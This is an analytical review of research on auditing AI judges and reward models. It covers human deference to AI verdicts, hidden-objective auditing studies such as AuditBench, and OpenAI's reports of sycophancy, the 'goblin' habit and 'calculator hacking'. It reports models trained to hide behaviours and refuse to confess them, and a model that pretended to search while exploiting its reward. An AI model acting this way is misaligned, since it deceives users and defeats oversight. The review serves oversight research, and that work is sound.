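A generative judge usually gives its reasons and its verdict together. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of this output help people. Their AI rater, built at Google DeepMind, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and rates a sentence as accurate or inaccurate. It correctly rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. It was right on only about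 60% of these, while people working alone were right on 69.3%.

Seeing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy to 73.3%. Versions that added the rater's reasoning and verdict brought no significant improvement over working alone, because the extra text made people more likely to agree with the rater whether it was right or wrong. On sentences where the rater was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% unaided to 79.3% with quotations alone, and to 86% with the reasoning and verdict as well. On sentences where the rater was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% unaided and 64.0% with quotations alone, but fell significantly below the unaided level when people also saw the reasoning and verdict.

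Quotations also stopped improving raters' accuracy after the pool of raters had gained practice, and the full output with a confidence score reduced it. An interface for auditing a judge could therefore show the passages the judge relied on and withhold its verdict until the overseer has reached their own. This suggestion extrapolates from fact-checking, since the study didn't involve preference judgments.

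Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found similar deference. They gave each of 192 people four hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with a chatbot to consult. Participants knew the chatbot was usually right, and its initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every initial answer.

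Each person had one question on which the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the chatbot had switched to the right answer by itself. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. People who first read arguments for both answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly better overall. An overseer could likewise look for contradictions by questioning a judge several times about one verdict.

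Overall accuracy can hide this kind of deference. If a judge is right 90% of the time, an overseer who approves every verdict is also right 90% of the time but catches none of the judge's errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore divide cases into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without an explanation. They then average the reader's accuracy across the groups. A reader who approves every answer scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5.

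In one study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. The difference is about four of the 152 judgments in each condition, which is too small to show that explanations made the students less accurate. The result suggests that explanations add little for people who can check the work themselves.

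Zhu and colleagues also used language models as readers to study the effect of training. The readers had accepted some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems before seeing an explanation. They caught 71.7% of these errors when given explanations from an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on examples, but 60.2% when the model had also been trained on preferences. The researchers suggest that preference training made the wrong explanations more fluent and so more convincing. Judges whose training rewards the quality of their critiques might change in the same way.

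Explanations sometimes help people resist a wrong verdict. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw only a wrong AI prediction, they still chose the right answer 27.5% of the time. This recovery rate was highest, though still below 50%, when they saw an AI explanation, which also raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, which may be why people could test the explanation against the text.

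*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) is the study closest to an audit of a rubric judge. Its judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria and gives a rationale for each score. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos alone, then saw the judge's scores and rationales and said how far they agreed. The researchers had changed 34 of the scores by at least two points, and later excluded eight of these planted errors as invalid. Experts' agreement separated the remaining 26 from sound scores with an AUC of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The experts' own average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

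These experts had advantages that an overseer might lack. They had already watched and scored every video, they were instructed not to copy the judge, and the researchers kept only planted errors that could be detected from the video. If the rationales weren't changed to match the altered scores, the experts could also have noticed some errors from the mismatch. The reference scores took the judge's commentary into account, which may have made the assisted ratings look more accurate than they were.

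*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing annotators a model's suggested labels raised their overlap with the model by 40% or more at the usual threshold. If overseers label answers after reading the judge's verdicts, their agreement will make the judge look more accurate than it is. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in standard metrics.

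Using AI judges instead of human auditors doesn't avoid the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on questions about images. The judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, so it barely reflected the change.

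### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic and outside collaborators tested whether auditors could discover what a model had learned from rewards (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained a model on synthetic documents about invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then taught it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited biases it had only read about. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models favour.

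Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but only four teams took part, and the one that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The training data also included documents that described the biases outright, which an overseer can't normally expect. All four teams audited the policy. None had a judge's critiques to read, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether critiques would have helped.

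Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, using an AI investigator. They released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. The investigator included the behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that generated many varied openings and collected the model's continuations. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models trained on synthetic documents, but made little difference on those trained on example conversations.

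Some tools produced accurate clues that did not help the investigator. The investigator used the tools too rarely, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A person with thousands of critiques to read could have the same difficulties. Models trained on synthetic documents were the easiest to audit. The Anthropic exercise used such documents, so it may make hidden objectives look easier to find than they usually are.

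### Behaviour that developers traced to a reward

OpenAI names a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and changes to the freshness of the data as possible causes of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company recognized the problem after release, during two days of monitoring early use. It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the click-based reward, so the clicks' role is plausible but unproven.

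OpenAI does not discuss whether a more inspectable reward would have exposed the problem earlier, so any answer is a judgment. Such a reward probably would not have been enough. Clicks do not record users' reasons for clicking. Tracking each reward signal separately during training might have shown approval rising while the primary signal stalled, and a rubric criterion against flattery might have caught the change directly. But OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and the company still had no release test for it. OpenAI also decided to launch despite the testers' unease, and no reward design would have prevented that decision.

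OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy style, probably because the model's own outputs became training examples for later stages. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone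 found the cause, also had the habit.

Scores and texts were enough for this diagnosis. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a scalar head or a judge that wrote critiques. Critiques might have sped up the search if they kept praising creature metaphors, though this is also a judgment. A reader would have had little reason to object to any single critique. Counting the words most overrepresented in high-scoring outputs would probably have revealed the pattern sooner, whatever the reward model's design. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same output again would have tested the cause more directly.

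A third case, "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, comes second-hand from an OpenAI passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader. A bug in training rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment, and was revealed by an evaluation built from real user traffic. The passage doesn't explain the bug, but if a written rule gave credit for any call to the tool, someone reading that rule could have seen the loophole before training. A critique of the final answer would have been less useful unless the judge could also see what the model had typed into the browser.

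### What outsiders can inspect

Users could see the goblins in the model's outputs, but they could not score two sentences with the Nerdy reward and compare the results. How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes.

| What is public | What an outsider can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a reward model, as with Skywork's | Score any text, edit answers, examine activations | Which policies trained on it, and with what other rewards |
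| Preference data, as with HelpSteer3 | Look for patterns in the choices and train a new reward model | What a developer's own reward model learned from the data |
| Rubrics, as with HealthBench | Read the criteria and grade answers with another judge | How a private judge grades the same criteria |
| Prompts and outputs of a closed judge, as with *EduPanel* | Recompute the results and compare reasons with scores | The judge's activations and parameters |
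| Only the finished policy | Test its behaviour | The reward, its data and its reasons |

Dong and colleagues released their judge's prompts, rubric, raw outputs and planted errors, but the judge runs on a Gemini model whose weights are private. An outsider can check their arithmetic, read every rationale and repeat the runs for as long as Google offers that version of the model, but can't inspect the model's internals.

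Outsiders can examine open-weight reward models such as Skywork's, but the flaws they find may not resemble those of the private rewards used to train the most widely used policies. If developers published the rubric for a private reward, readers could find missing or badly weighted criteria. They would still need a sample of the grades to find errors in how the judge applies the rubric.

### Why case reports cannot rank designs

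Developers can report only the faults they find, and a more inspectable design makes faults easier to find. Suppose single-score reward models contain 20 serious faults, of which developers find two, while rubric-based models contain eight, of which developers find six. If developers publish everything they find, the rubric-based models will appear to have three times as many serious faults, even though they have fewer and only two remain undiscovered, compared with 18 in the single-score models.

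Developers also choose what to publish. Users had already noticed the sycophancy and the goblins, so OpenAI had a reason to explain them, but a fault that nobody outside the company noticed might never appear in a report. All three cases come from one company, and none compares two designs on the same task. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI made several changes at once. Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether the faults could have been detected earlier, because anyone who knows to look for goblins will find them in almost any record of the training.

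Researchers could avoid these problems with an experiment that plants the same flaw in a scalar-head model, a multi-objective model, a critique-writing judge and a rubric judge, then gives comparable groups of auditors equal time with each. They would also include some reward models with no planted flaw, and count both the flaws found and the false alarms. *AuditBench* does something similar for policies, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for reward models.
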